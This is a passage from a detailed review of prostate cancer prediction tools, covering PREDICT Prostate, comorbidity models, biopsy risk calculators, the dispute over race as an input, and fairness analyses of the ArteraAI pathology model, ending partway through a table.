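The c-index is lower within treatment groups because they are more uniform than the whole cohort and because treatment is one of the model's inputs. In Sweden, 30% of the men on hormone therapy alone died of prostate cancer during follow-up, compared with 2.6% of the surgery patients. A pair of one man from each group is easy to rank, and the model's multipliers for the two treatments differ by a factor of five. The overall c-index includes many such pairs, which a c-index within a treatment group leaves out.

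Thurtle and colleagues describe the fall as inevitable for a tool that does not target one treatment. It was not quite inevitable, since the c-index for prostate cancer death was 0.88 among men on active surveillance, higher than for the whole cohort. Still, 0.78 to 0.81 is a better guide than 0.85 for a man choosing between monitoring and radical treatment, because hormone therapy alone is not one of his options. Among men who had radical treatment, the model ranked prostate cancer deaths about as well as CAPRA, a simple American points score (0.784 against 0.780). It had a clearer advantage for death from any cause (0.67 against 0.63) because CAPRA does not include other illnesses.

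### Models with detailed comorbidity

PREDICT Prostate's yes-or-no comorbidity input leaves out much of the information in Swedish registers. Ventimiglia, Gedeborg and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of comorbidity indices and estimates of life expectancy*, searched ten years of hospital diagnoses for 90,319 men with prostate cancer and found a Charlson score of 1 or more in 37% of them. In the PREDICT Prostate validation, which also required a recent admission, only 10% counted as having a comorbidity. Among men in their sixties in the 2025 study, the c-index for death from any cause within a year was 0.65 for the Charlson score and 0.79 for one of the richer indices they tested, which also uses how recent and frequent the diagnoses were and how long the man spent in hospital. Ventimiglia and colleagues intend these richer indices for register research, not clinical use.

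Kent and colleagues built their life-expectancy model for use in clinics. They combined several sources because no set of prostate cancer records was large enough to estimate the effect of each illness. The starting risk for each age comes from American life tables, shifted by three years to allow for the better health of men who seek treatment. The effects of 14 conditions come from a British model based on life insurance records. A doctor multiplies the odds of death by the odds ratio for each condition the man has. In the examples below, a man of 65 starts with an 18% chance of dying of a cause other than prostate cancer within ten years, or odds of 18 to 82.

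| Condition | Odds ratio | Risk of death from other causes within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 18% |
| Mild asthma | 1.17 | 20% |
| Angina | 1.55 | 25% |
| Current smoker | 2.00 | 31% |
| Angina and current smoker | 3.10 | 40% |
| Congestive heart failure | 3.82 | 46% |

PREDICT Prostate's multiplier of 1.89 raises the same 18% risk to 31% for any man with a qualifying illness and hospital admission. The model would underestimate the risk for the man with heart failure and leave the smoker with no admission at 18%.

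Kent and colleagues tested their model on 2,898 American men diagnosed in 1994 and 1995, of whom 1,041 died of other causes. The c-index was 0.72 at 10 years and 0.73 at 15. Calibration was generally good, but the model overestimated deaths within 10 years among men with a predicted risk above 50%.

The test data lacked several of the model's inputs, including smoking, asthma and atrial fibrillation, and defined high blood pressure more loosely. Kent and colleagues reasoned that complete data would improve calibration for most men but leave the model overestimating deaths in the oldest and sickest. They did not think this mattered, because a doctor would make the same decision whether a man's 15-year risk was 90% or 95%. That is true at 90%, but in their ten-year results the overestimation begins at a risk of about 50%. A man with that risk has a life expectancy of about ten years, the point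 at which guidelines stop recommending radical treatment, so an overestimate could lead him to miss a treatment that would help him.

PREDICT Prostate predicted too few deaths from other causes in the highest-risk Swedish men, while the detailed model predicted too many in the highest-risk American men. This overestimate may be partly due to multiplying the odds for each illness, which treats the illnesses as independent. Illnesses such as angina, heart attack and heart failure tend to occur together and share their effects.

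More detail about illness also has a limited effect on ranking. Zelic, Westerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adaption of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center Nomograms*, built a model from 31,106 Swedish men who had surgery, with separate inputs for seven conditions. Although surgeons had judged these men fit for an operation, 47% had at least one of the conditions. The inputs improved predictions of death from other causes but hardly changed those of prostate cancer death. Even so, the c-index for other deaths was only 0.67, compared with 0.81 for prostate cancer death in the preoperative version. Because its baseline comes from surgery patients, the model was well calibrated for them without measuring how surgeons chose them, but it cannot predict what would happen to a man if he did not have surgery.

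Information a man reports about himself may help prediction more than additional diagnoses. *Predicting the 10-year risk of death from other causes in men* found that age, comorbidity, smoking, marital status and self-rated general health predicted death from other causes as well as much longer assessments did. American life tables, which guidelines recommend for this purpose, overestimated the risk for most men in that study.

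### Tests by age, comorbidity, grade and race since 2020

No study since 2020 appears to have published PREDICT Prostate's calibration separately by age, comorbidity, grade or race, although several studies have published such results for PREDICT Breast. The earlier evidence is limited. In Singapore, the developers found that the model underpredicted prostate cancer deaths among men with the highest-grade tumours (grade group 5), predicting 30.6 deaths when 36 occurred. In England, they reported that calibration was best in men with low-risk to intermediate-risk disease. There is no published observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio for men with and without comorbidity recorded in the model.

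The gap is widest for race. In the English data, 77% of the men were White and ethnicity was unknown for 21%. The c-index was similar in Singapore, which the developers suggested may mean that ethnicity is not a key determinant of prognosis. But the c-index measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, and in Singapore the model predicted 12% too few prostate cancer deaths. In 2020, Thurtle and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested the tool in men of African descent and called for validation in other ethnic groups.

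The closest thing to such a test is a study of American veterans by Justice and colleagues. They checked a tool for death from other causes by age (under 65 or older), race (Black or White), Hispanic ethnicity and treatment, and found it well calibrated in every group. Its c-index was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for age and the Charlson score alone. A second tool, which predicts prostate cancer death, was also well calibrated in each group. Two of PREDICT Prostate's developers are co-authors, but this tool appears in the abstract only as "the prostate cancer mortality tool", so the result cannot count as a validation of PREDICT Prostate. The cohort included 4,947 Black men, but 86% of all deaths in the cohort were from causes other than prostate cancer, so any estimate of calibration for prostate cancer death in Black men is based on far fewer deaths than the cohort's size suggests.

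## Prostate biopsy calculators: tumour grade, earlier tests and race

PREDICT Prostate is for men whose tumour a pathologist has already graded. Biopsy calculators are used earlier, when a man with a raised PSA level or a suspicious examination is deciding whether to have a biopsy. A biopsy can cause infection. *A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators* (Carbunaru, Nettey and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that American doctors perform about a million biopsies a year, of which 54% find no cancer and 25% find a tumour that would probably never cause harm.

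### Two calculators and two definitions of cancer

The Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group (PBCG) built its calculator from the biopsies of 5,992 men at North American clinics. Its inputs are age, PSA, family history, African ancestry (yes or no), any previous negative biopsy, and the result of a rectal examination, in which the doctor feels the prostate for lumps. The Rotterdam calculator, developed from a Dutch screening trial, uses PSA, the rectal examination, previous biopsy and prostate volume, but not age, family history or race. Volume helps because a large healthy prostate releases more PSA than a small one, but measuring it requires an ultrasound probe or an MRI scan. A newer version of the Rotterdam calculator also uses the PI-RADS score, a radiologist's rating from 1 to 5 of how suspicious the MRI looks.

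The PBCG calculator gives each man two probabilities, one for any cancer and one for aggressive cancer, according to *Study evaluates polygenic risk score for prostate cancer risk prediction* (2023), a news article from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Aggressive means grade group 2 or higher, which urologists call clinically significant. The two probabilities can be far apart. *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator* (Engel, Palsdottir and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 5,841 Swedish men who had a biopsy, 38% had any cancer and 18% had significant cancer.

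The definition of a "significant" tumour varies between calculators and has changed over time. The Rotterdam calculator also counts tumours of stage T2b or above, whatever their grade. That should raise its predictions, but the old trial's methods lower them. Doctors then took six tissue samples, where they now take ten to twelve, so they missed more tumours. Pathologists also graded the samples before the grading rules changed in 2005, and would now put some of those grade group 1 tumours in grade group 2.

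### Screened men and referred men

Engel and colleagues tested the Rotterdam and PBCG calculators on men from a Stockholm screening study, which invited men aged 50 to 69 from the general population and offered a biopsy to those with a PSA of 3 or more. The Rotterdam calculator also comes from a screening trial, but only 9% of the men having a first biopsy in that trial had significant cancer, half the Stockholm rate. The PBCG men had come to clinics for testing or follow-up, and 32% had significant cancer. They had a higher median PSA than the Stockholm men (6.0 against 4.2), and more of them had an abnormal examination (28% against 10%).

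| | Rotterdam | PBCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median predicted risk of significant cancer | 3.3% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Calibration slope | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Men advised to have a biopsy at a 4% threshold | 43% | 99.9% |

The Rotterdam calculator ranked men by risk better than the PBCG calculator, probably because it includes prostate volume, but its predictions were far too low. At the 4% threshold that its developers recommend, it would have avoided 57% of biopsies and missed 30% of the significant cancers. At any threshold below 13%, using it was worse than doing a biopsy on every man. The PBCG calculator's predictions were too high, as expected for a model built on referred patients, and the odds of significant cancer were about 0.7 times what it predicted. At thresholds of about 7% and above, it still had a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man. At 4%, the two calculators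 gave the same advice to only 36% of the men.

Recalibration on the Swedish data moved the median predictions to 13% and 14%. Agreement at the 4% threshold rose to 92%, which means little because both calculators then recommended a biopsy for nearly everyone. At the 10% threshold, they agreed for 75% of the men. The paper describes the correction as a change to the intercept, which would multiply every man's odds by the same factor. But the Rotterdam calculator's lower quartile rose from 2.1% to 11%, and its upper quartile from 7.1% to 17%. The odds therefore rose 5.8-fold and 2.7-fold, so the correction must also have changed the relative spread of the odds.

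The PBCG calculator's error reversed in a hospital population, where it underestimated risk. Hermanns, Wettstein and colleagues (2024), in *BioPrev-C*, tested it on 156 men at a Zurich hospital, all of whom had an MRI before their biopsy. It predicted significant cancer in 40.4% of the men, and doctors found it in 46.2%. The Rotterdam calculator predicted 24.8%. The team's own calculator was the best at ranking the men by risk (AUC 0.88), but it predicted 53.9%, even though it was built at another Zurich hospital.

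### MRI-based calculators and men whom another test selected

Doctors increasingly use MRI to decide who needs a biopsy, which changes the mix of men who have one. *Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Risk Calculators to Predict Prostate Cancer Risk* (Patel, Remmers and colleagues, 2024) tested four MRI-based calculators on 2,181 men in three cohorts. Two of the calculators are American (PLUM and UCLA-Cornell) and two are European (Van Leeuwen and the MRI version of the Rotterdam calculator).

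| Cohort | Men | Significant cancer | AUC, range of the four | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trondheim, Norway | 303 | 41.3% | 0.90 | Rotterdam best, then PLUM; the others predicted too much |
| Birmingham, Alabama | 371 | 34.2% | 0.83–0.85 | Rotterdam and PLUM reasonable; the others predicted too much |
| Chicago | 1,507 | 47.6% | 0.79–0.83 | All predicted too little |

In Chicago, doctors used an additional blood test, the Prostate Health Index, for more than 80% of patients when deciding on an MRI or biopsy. More than 30% of the men who had an MRI then avoided a biopsy. The men who had a biopsy were at higher risk than their PSA and MRI results suggested, and the calculators had no input for the extra test. Suppose a calculator correctly estimates a 30% risk for a group of 100 men, and doctors then use the blood test to send 40 of them home, 4 of whom have cancer. Of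 the 60 who have a biopsy, 26 (43%) have cancer, so the 30% estimate is too low for them.

Patel and colleagues also report that the Van Leeuwen model had a negative calibration slope in Chicago, which would mean that men with higher predicted risks had less cancer. That is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0.80 in the same men, so the slope may be a calculation error. The model also overpredicted in the other two cohorts, and this is better evidence against the model than the slope.

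*External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators* (Grießner, Luck and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer calculators, the Rotterdam MRI calculator and one by Radtke, on 97 men having a first biopsy in Salzburg. The results were similar to Stockholm's. The AUCs were 0.768 for the Rotterdam calculator and 0.774 for Radtke's. But 35.1% of the men had significant cancer, while the Rotterdam calculator predicted 18.0% (O/E 1.94) and Radtke's predicted 48.2% (O/E 0.73). At a threshold of 20%, the Rotterdam calculator would have spared 64 men a biopsy and missed 12 of the 34 significant cancers. Radtke's would have spared seven men and missed none.

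The Rotterdam website could not score 50 of the 164 Salzburg men, 43 of them because their age was outside its permitted range. Of the unscored men, 47 were having a first biopsy, and they were generally older and had higher PSA levels. In these 47 men, Radtke's calculator did worse than biopsying every man at thresholds of 12% and 20%. The group is small, but the result shows how comparing calculators only on men whom all of them can score can hide weaker performance in the rest.

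### A previous negative biopsy

A man whose PSA stays high after a negative biopsy is less likely to have significant cancer than a man with the same PSA and no earlier biopsy, because he has already been checked for a tumour once. In the Stockholm data, 27 of the 458 men with a previous negative biopsy had significant cancer (5.9%), compared with 1,027 of the other 5,383 (19.1%). If a model that ignored earlier biopsies gave both groups the average risk of 18%, its prediction would be about three times the actual rate for men with a negative biopsy and almost right for everyone else. The error would hardly affect the overall calibration.

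PBCG uses a single yes-or-no input for a previous negative biopsy. The Rotterdam group has separate calculators for men with and without one, so every weight can differ between the two groups. The PBCG input cannot record how thorough the earlier biopsy was, although a negative result from six samples is less reassuring than one from twelve. The share of men with a previous negative biopsy also varies widely between clinics. It was 52% in the Alabama cohort and 3% in the Chicago cohort that Patel and colleagues used.

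### Drugs that lower PSA

Finasteride and dutasteride treat an enlarged prostate by blocking the conversion of testosterone into a more potent hormone. They also lower PSA by about half (Busato, 2020, *Use of 5α-reductase inhibitor and delay in prostate cancer diagnosis and treatment*). In the randomised trial reported in *The effect of 3-month finasteride challenge on biomarkers for predicting cancer outcome*, PSA fell by a median of 49% within 90 days. The paper proposes doubling a treated man's PSA before using it.

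Neither the PBCG calculator nor the Rotterdam calculator has an input for these drugs. One of the Chicago calculators described below divides the odds of significant cancer by 1.67 for each halving of PSA. If the same weight applied here, a man with a true risk of 30% whose PSA had halved on treatment would get a prediction of about 20%.

The validations did not find this underestimate. Morote, Borque-Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the barcelona magnetic resonance imaging predictive model*, tested an MRI-based calculator whose developers had excluded men on the drugs. Of the 2,212 Catalan men in the study, 120 had taken one of the drugs for more than a year. The AUC was 0.85 for these men and 0.82 for the others, and calibration was slightly better for the men on the drugs. Their median PSA was 8.0, against 7.3 in the other men, and 42.5% of them had significant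 cancer, against 44.7% of the others. If the drugs had halved their PSA, their untreated median would have been about 16, and more of them should have had significant cancer.

Larger prostates probably explain part of this. The median volume was 69 ml among men on the drugs and 53 ml among the rest, and a large prostate produces more PSA even without cancer. The drugs may also prevent some tumours. Busato cites a trial of 18,000 men in which finasteride lowered the chance of a prostate cancer diagnosis by 25%. In the two Chicago cohorts described below, 10 of 51 men taking the drugs had significant cancer (20%), compared with 217 of 634 others (34%). Doubling their PSA would have raised the predictions for a group that had significant cancer less often.

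Morote and colleagues also report that the calculator could spare 25% of treated men a biopsy without missing a significant cancer. They chose the biopsy threshold after seeing the results, so that it missed none of the 51 cancers, and it would probably perform less well in new patients. A biopsy study also cannot include men whose PSA stays below the referral level because of the drug. The delayed diagnoses that concern Busato would happen in these men, before anyone uses a calculator.

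### The PBCG calculator in Black, White and Hispanic men

Carbunaru and colleagues compared the PBCG calculator with an older American one, from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT), on 954 men who had a first biopsy in Chicago between 2009 and 2014. Both calculators use race. The last two columns cover "low-risk" men, defined as those with a PSA below 10 whose biopsy found no significant cancer.

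| Group | Men | Significant cancer | Median predicted risk, PBCG | Median predicted risk, PCPT | Low-risk men flagged at 30%, PBCG | Low-risk men flagged at 30%, PCPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 463 | 37.8% | 45% | 25% | 59% | 12% |
| White | 355 | 33.8% | 26% | 7% | 27% | 0% |
| Other | 136 | 19.1% | 37.5% | 11.5% | 38% | 0% |

The PBCG calculator overestimated cancer risk in Black men, and using it would have sent low-risk Black men for biopsy at more than twice the rate of low-risk White men. Some gap would remain even with perfect calibration, because a calibrated score flags a larger share of healthy people in a higher-risk group, and the Black men had a higher median PSA (7.8 against 4.8). The AUCs were similar, at 0.68 for Black men and 0.66 for White men, so they did not reveal the problem.

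The overprediction was largest in the third group, in which 103 of the 136 men were Hispanic. The PBCG calculator treats the men in this group like White men, so its race input cannot have caused the overprediction for them. The race input may also not explain all of the error in Black men.

Carbunaru and colleagues suggest that the PCPT calculator may serve minority men better than PBCG, because at a 30% threshold it avoids many more biopsies with similar rates of missed cancer. They define that rate as the share of men below the threshold who have significant cancer. Across the full group of 954 men, it was 28% with PCPT and 23% with PBCG. However, PCPT would have missed 207 (64%) of the 321 significant cancers, and PBCG 85 (26%).

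### Calculators built for Black men

The same Chicago group then built three calculators using only Black men's data, described in *Development and Validation of a Prostate Biopsy Risk Calculator in Black Men* (Mistry, Sun and Sweis, 2024). Mistry-Sun 1 uses only PSA and previous negative biopsy, Mistry-Sun 2 adds the rectal examination, and Mistry-Sun 3 also includes age, family history and prostate volume. The team developed them on 393 men and tested them on 292 men from a later period. The C-statistics were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 for PBCG.

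The paper reports the numbers of biopsies and missed cancers for the 276 men with complete data, 101 of whom had significant cancer. The net benefits below are calculated from those numbers at a threshold of 30%.

| Calculator | Biopsies | Significant cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistry-Sun 1 | 74 | 55 | 28 | 0.12 |
| Mistry-Sun 2 | 57 | 60 | 16 | 0.12 |
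| Mistry-Sun 3 | 93 | 42 | 34 | 0.16 |
| PBCG | 139 | 31 | 69 | 0.15 |
| PCPT | 104 | 46 | 49 | 0.12 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 276 | 0 | 175 | 0.09 |

Mistry and colleagues emphasise that Mistry-Sun 2 led to the fewest needless biopsies, but it also missed 60 of the 101 cancers and had a lower net benefit than PBCG. Only Mistry-Sun 3 beat PBCG, and part of its advantage must come from prostate volume, which PBCG does not use. At a threshold of 10%, the new calculators did slightly better than PBCG. They missed no cancers, while PBCG placed 12 men below the threshold, three of whom had significant cancer.

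The paper argues that established calculators overestimate risk in Black men because they add a fixed term for race. Its calibration plots do not fit that explanation, since PBCG underestimated risk in the newer cohort. The error changed direction within one city in about a decade, even though significant cancer was about as common in the newer cohort as in the earlier PBCG study (36.0% and 37.8%). However, the two studies selected men differently.

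MRI could improve on all of these tools, but Mistry and colleagues excluded 110 men who had an MRI before their biopsy, to build a basic model that reflects the care their patients receive. They cite a study in which Black men had 60% lower odds than other men of getting an MRI. The scans may also need to be interpreted differently for men of different races. In *Evaluating PI-RADS lesions and clinically significant prostate cancer*, an analysis of a randomised trial, Black men with a PI-RADS score of 3 or 4 had 20% higher odds of significant cancer than White men with other risk factors held equal. None of the Asian men's lesions with a score of 3 contained significant cancer. A calculator that gives each score the same weight for every man would not account for these differences.

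### Staging models and genetic scores

After a diagnosis, surgeons use staging models to estimate whether the cancer has spread beyond the prostate. *Addressing racial disparities in prostate cancer pathology prediction models* (Mottaghi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models on 4,139 American veterans, 1,138 of them Black. The Michigan Urological Surgery Improvement Collaborative (MUSIC) built one of the four in general urology practices because models from specialist centres tend to overpredict elsewhere. The MUSIC model's AUC for spread to the lymph nodes was 0.770, slightly below the 0.792 of the widely used Memorial Sloan Kettering model.

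MUSIC was better calibrated, however, and had a higher net benefit, especially among Black men. Its AUC for lymph node spread was still lower in Black men (0.696) than in White men (0.796), and its calibration was worse in Black men for both lymph node spread and growth through the prostate's outer layer. The Black men were a median of three years younger and had lower-stage disease, which could account for some of the difference in AUC. For the other outcomes, the AUCs were similar in the two groups.

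The gap can be much wider for genetic scores, which add up the effects of many common DNA variants. In *PRState*, Pagadala, Linscott and colleagues (2022) built scores using data from men of European ancestry, men of African ancestry and both groups combined, then tested each score on 4,533 men of African ancestry.

| Ancestry of the men used to build the score | AUC, genes alone | AUC with age and family history |
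| --- | --- | --- |
| European | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| African | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The European score was barely better than chance. Variants in these scores are often only markers that people inherit together with the variant that affects risk, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations. The frequency of the variants differs too, as *Benchmarking multi-ancestry prostate cancer polygenic risk scores in a real-world cohort* explains. Combining ancestries removed most of the loss in this study, but larger scores still have a gap. One such score uses 269 variants and was built on more than 230,000 men of several ancestries. Among men of European ancestry, the odds of cancer in the top tenth of scores were 5.06 times those in the middle tenth, compared with 3.74 times among men of African ancestry, according to the review *From inherited susceptibility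 to tumor state*.

### The dispute over race as an input

The case for including race is that Black men's risk is higher than their other inputs predict. *Prediction of future risk of any and higher-grade prostate cancer* (Gelfond, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 67,002 men followed in two American trials. With PSA, age, family history and other factors held equal, Black men were diagnosed with prostate cancer at 1.37 times the rate of other men in one trial and 1.29 times in the other. Both trials tested PSA every year, so unequal access to the test is unlikely to explain the difference, though unequal use of biopsies might. A calculator that leaves out race, and has no other input that captures the difference, would underestimate risk for Black men and slightly overestimate it for everyone else.

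Hougen, Sjoberg and colleagues (2024), in *Adding a coefficient for race to the 4Kscore improves calibration*, compared a commercial blood test that does not use race with a version that adds a correction for Black men. They used the results of 85 Black men to choose a correction of 0.6 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by 1.82, and then tested it on 205 other Black men at a Veterans Affairs hospital. The mean predicted risk of high-grade cancer rose from 25% to 37%, and both calibration and net benefit improved. The AUC in a combined group of Black and non-Black men hardly changed (0.825 and 0.828). Within the Black group it could not change, because the correction does not change how the men rank by predicted risk.

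For a Black man whose true risk is 15%, the uncorrected test would give about 9%, so he might decline a biopsy if the threshold were 10%. This error matters more because Black men in the United States die of prostate cancer at twice the rate of White men, as Mistry and colleagues note.

Adam Murphy, the urologist who led the Chicago studies, has described the opposite harm. In a Urology Times (2024) interview, he said that the calculators almost always pushed his Black patients towards a biopsy, and he cited what he called an inflation factor for race. If a calculator applies a race correction of 1.82 where none is needed, a man with a true risk of 8% gets a prediction of 14% and may have a needless biopsy. But in a talk summarised in Grand Rounds in Urology's *Prostate Cancer in Black Men*, Murphy warned that tools can miss more cancers in Black men unless they are recalibrated. Both concerns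 can be valid, because one calculator's race term can be too large while another calculator without one underestimates risk.

A deeper objection is that race stands in for unmeasured causes, which could include inherited variants, exposures, or differences in when doctors refer men for a biopsy. Using a single number for race treats these causes as a fixed property of every Black man, although the Chicago participants described themselves as African American, West African, Central African and Afro-Caribbean. If part of the number reflects late referral or poor access to MRI, it will be wrong once care improves, and doctors may mistake the higher risk for a biological difference and see no reason to improve care.

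Building a separate calculator for Black men does not avoid this objection, because the doctor must still use race to choose the calculator, and every weight then depends on race. Unlike a single added race term, a separate calculator lets the weights differ, but it leaves fewer patients for estimating them. Measuring the causes directly, for example through prostate volume or genetic ancestry, would answer the objection better, but only if Black men get the tests. Until then, the 4Kscore result supports a race term where a calculator underestimates Black men's risk, and the two Chicago studies of PBCG show that the term needs repeated checks.

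### Gay and bisexual men

Underrepresentation in validation studies does not always lead to worse predictions. Gay and bisexual men make up 3–6% of American men but few of the patients in these studies, and behavioural and anatomical differences could affect their PSA levels, examinations or MRI scans. Fink, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Prostate Cancer Risk Prediction Tools*, compared 243 men who have sex with men with 243 heterosexual men matched on age, PSA, race and MRI status. All had a biopsy at one American centre. Abnormal rectal examinations were more common among the men who have sex with men (12.8% against 6.6%) but did not indicate a higher risk of significant cancer. A PI-RADS score of 3 or more identified 94% of significant cancers in men who have sex with men and 87% in heterosexual men. The MRI-based calculators, including PLUM and UCLA-Cornell,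 also had higher AUCs in men who have sex with men.

Fink and colleagues conclude that doctors can use current tools for these men without recalibration. They assessed calibration, but their abstract supports this conclusion with AUCs and sensitivity and gives no calibration figures. In Salzburg, two calculators with nearly equal AUCs predicted average risks of 18% and 48% for the same men.

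## Machine-learning prognosis in prostate cancer: race, stage and fairness training

The prostate models described so far use a few facts that a doctor can enter on a web page. Machine-learning models can also use the microscope image of the tumour or dozens of fields from hospital records. Their developers have begun to test them for fairness between racial groups, and one team has trained networks to be fair.

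### How ArteraAI turns a biopsy into a score

ArteraAI Prostate is a commercial test from the American company Artera. A laboratory scans a man's biopsy slides, and software combines the images with his age, PSA, tumour stage and Gleason score (from which pathologists derive grade groups), but does not use his race.

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process in one piece, and researchers know only what happened to the man, not which part of the tissue mattered. The developers' solution was multiple-instance learning with attention, according to the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. In this method, the software cuts the slide into small tiles, and a network turns each tile i into a list of numbers, hᵢ. Another part of the network gives each tile a weight, aᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

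slide summary = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + …

During training, the network learns to give more weight to tiles that help predict the outcome. It then combines the summary with the clinical facts to produce a score. Artera's developers trained one version to predict distant metastasis (spread to other organs) and another to predict death from prostate cancer.

The training data came from five randomised trials of radiotherapy for cancer that had not visibly spread. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* reports that slides were available for 5,654 of the 7,764 men, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. Among men whose data were not used in training, the models ranked patients 9.2% to 14.6% better, in relative terms, than the risk groups American doctors most often use. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, authorised the test in July 2025.

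### African American men in the radiotherapy trials

Roach, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model*, compared the scores' performance in 948 African American men and 4,731 other men from five randomised trials. Another 29 men had no recorded race. The study measured performance with hazard ratios, given with 95% intervals in brackets.

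| Outcome | African American men | Other men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant metastasis | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.3) | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
| Death after metastasis | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) |

An earlier version of the study, presented in 2022, gives its hazard ratios per standard deviation of the score. A ratio of 1.4 means a man whose score is one standard deviation higher develops metastases at 1.4 times the rate. Roach and colleagues conclude that the algorithm performed well in both groups "without evidence of algorithmic bias". Imaging Technology News (2025) went further and described the predictive accuracy as "nearly identical".

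The hazard ratio per standard deviation of the score is 1.2 for African American men and 1.4 for other men. At two standard deviations above the average score, the metastasis rate is therefore 1.2² = 1.44 times the rate at the average score for African American men and 1.4² = 1.96 times for other men. The 2022 version, *Prostate cancer risk in African American men evaluated via digital histopathology* (Roach, Zhang and colleagues), found a gap of the same size (1.4 against 1.6), although the two analyses included largely the same men.

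An interaction test checks whether a hazard ratio differs between two groups. The p-values in the 2025 abstract (0.007 and 0.001 for African American men) instead test whether the score has any predictive value within each group. The published intervals allow a rough interaction test. For metastasis, the hazard ratio for African American men is 0.86 times that for the other group (interval 0.74 to 1.00, p-value about 0.04). For death after metastasis, it is 0.87 times that for the other group (interval 0.73 to 1.03, p-value about 0.10). Because the published figures have only one decimal place, the p-value for metastasis could be anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.3.

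A null result in such a test would also be weak evidence that the hazard ratios are equal. If the true hazard ratios were 1.2 and 1.4, a study with intervals this wide would detect the difference only about half the time. The 2022 abstract reports a five-year metastasis risk of 5% in both groups, or only about 47 of its 932 African American men.

### Similar scores and different death rates

Even equal hazard ratios would not show that the predicted risks are accurate. A hazard ratio describes how steeply risk rises with the score, but calibration also depends on the baseline risk. If two groups had the same hazard ratio but the second died at twice the rate of the first at every score, a test calibrated in the first group would predict about half the deaths in the second.

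The hazard ratios allow a guess at the calibration slope. If the test is calibrated for other men and uses a single curve for everyone, the slope for African American men would be ln(1.2)/ln(1.4), or about 0.5, though rounding allows anything from 0.4 to 0.7. If the average man has a 5% risk of metastasis, an African American man whose score is two standard deviations above average would be told his risk is 9.6% when it is 7.1%. One whose score is two standard deviations below average would be told 2.6% when his risk is 3.5%.

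The 2022 abstract has some indirect evidence on average calibration. For five-year metastasis, the median score was 0.044 in African American men and 0.043 in other men, and 5% of each group developed metastases, so the averages look about right if the score is a probability. However, 5% of African American men and 7% of other men died of prostate cancer within ten years, while Roach and colleagues report similar distributions of risk scores in the two groups. This implies miscalibration in at least one group. If the model predicted 7% for both, the O/E ratio in African American men would be about 0.7, although this rests on fewer than 50 deaths.

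The developers had trained the model on most of the men in the fairness test. The comparison in the 2022 abstract covers every man in the five trials who had usable slides, including those used for training. A model usually looks more accurate on the patients it was trained on, and this test cannot show whether that advantage was the same in both groups.

### The case for trial data, and its limits

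Sava (2025) interviewed Mack Roach, the radiation oncologist who led the study, for *AI Predicts Prostate Cancer Prognosis Fairly Across Races*. Roach argues that the trials are the right place to look for racial bias. In ordinary records, men receive different treatments, including surgery, radiotherapy and hormone therapy of varying length, so a difference in survival may only reflect a difference in care. Trial patients met the same entry criteria, received assigned treatments and had systematic long-term follow-up. Roach's team judged the algorithm fair because it improved prognostic predictions and did not appear to interact with race.

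This is a good argument about biology, and a meta-analysis of seven radiotherapy trials with 8,814 patients by Ma, Romero and colleagues (2021) supports it. Healio's *Definitive radiotherapy for prostate cancer benefits Black men more than white men* (2022) reports that Black men had more aggressive cancer at the start but better outcomes. African American men in the ArteraAI data also had higher PSA levels (a median of 12 against 10) and more high-grade tumours, but no more deaths from the cancer.

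A doctor in an ordinary clinic needs to know whether the predicted risk is accurate for a patient whose treatment may be late or incomplete. Black Americans die of prostate cancer at about twice the rate of White Americans, but much of that gap arises because more Black men get the disease, so it does not mean that a diagnosed Black man has twice the risk. Trial results still differ from national figures, and UCLA Health, where the meta-analysis was led, cautions that trial patients may not represent the general population. If worse care raises the death rate of Black men outside trials, a score calibrated on trial patients will predict too few deaths among them, even if the hazard ratios are similar. The trials would not reveal this error because they standardise care.

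Roach also concludes that there is no good evidence for using race to predict prognosis. That may be true after diagnosis and under equal treatment, but it does not settle the dispute over race in biopsy calculators, which estimate whether a man has cancer.

Artera had a stake in the result. The company funded the 2022 version with the National Institutes of Health. According to disclosures published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), four of the 20 authors worked for Artera and a fifth, Felix Feng, held its stock. Roach declared no tie to the company. The 2025 paper again lists Artera among its authors' institutions.

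The first test in African men living in Africa took place in Ghana. *An artificial intelligence digital pathology algorithm* notes that few studies have tried such models on samples from poorer countries. According to UroToday's *An AI digital pathology algorithm to predict outcomes* (2026), the researchers compared scores with recurrence and metastasis using Cox models, which estimate hazard ratios.

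### From localised to advanced cancer

ArteraAI's developers trained it on localised disease, and the first external tests covered similar disease. In 318 men from another radiotherapy trial, all with high-risk or locally advanced cancer, the hazard ratios were 2.33 for metastasis and 3.54 for prostate cancer death.

STAMPEDE, a large programme of trials for men starting long-term hormone therapy, provided a harder test. Parker, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of a digital pathology-based multimodal artificial intelligence-derived prognostic model*, applied the unchanged algorithm to 3,167 men, half of whom already had metastases. The hazard ratio for prostate cancer death was 1.40 per standard deviation increase in the score (1.30 to 1.51). Within each group, the researchers then compared the quarter of men with the highest scores with the rest.

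| Disease at the start | Died of prostate cancer within 5 years, lower three quarters of scores | Top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
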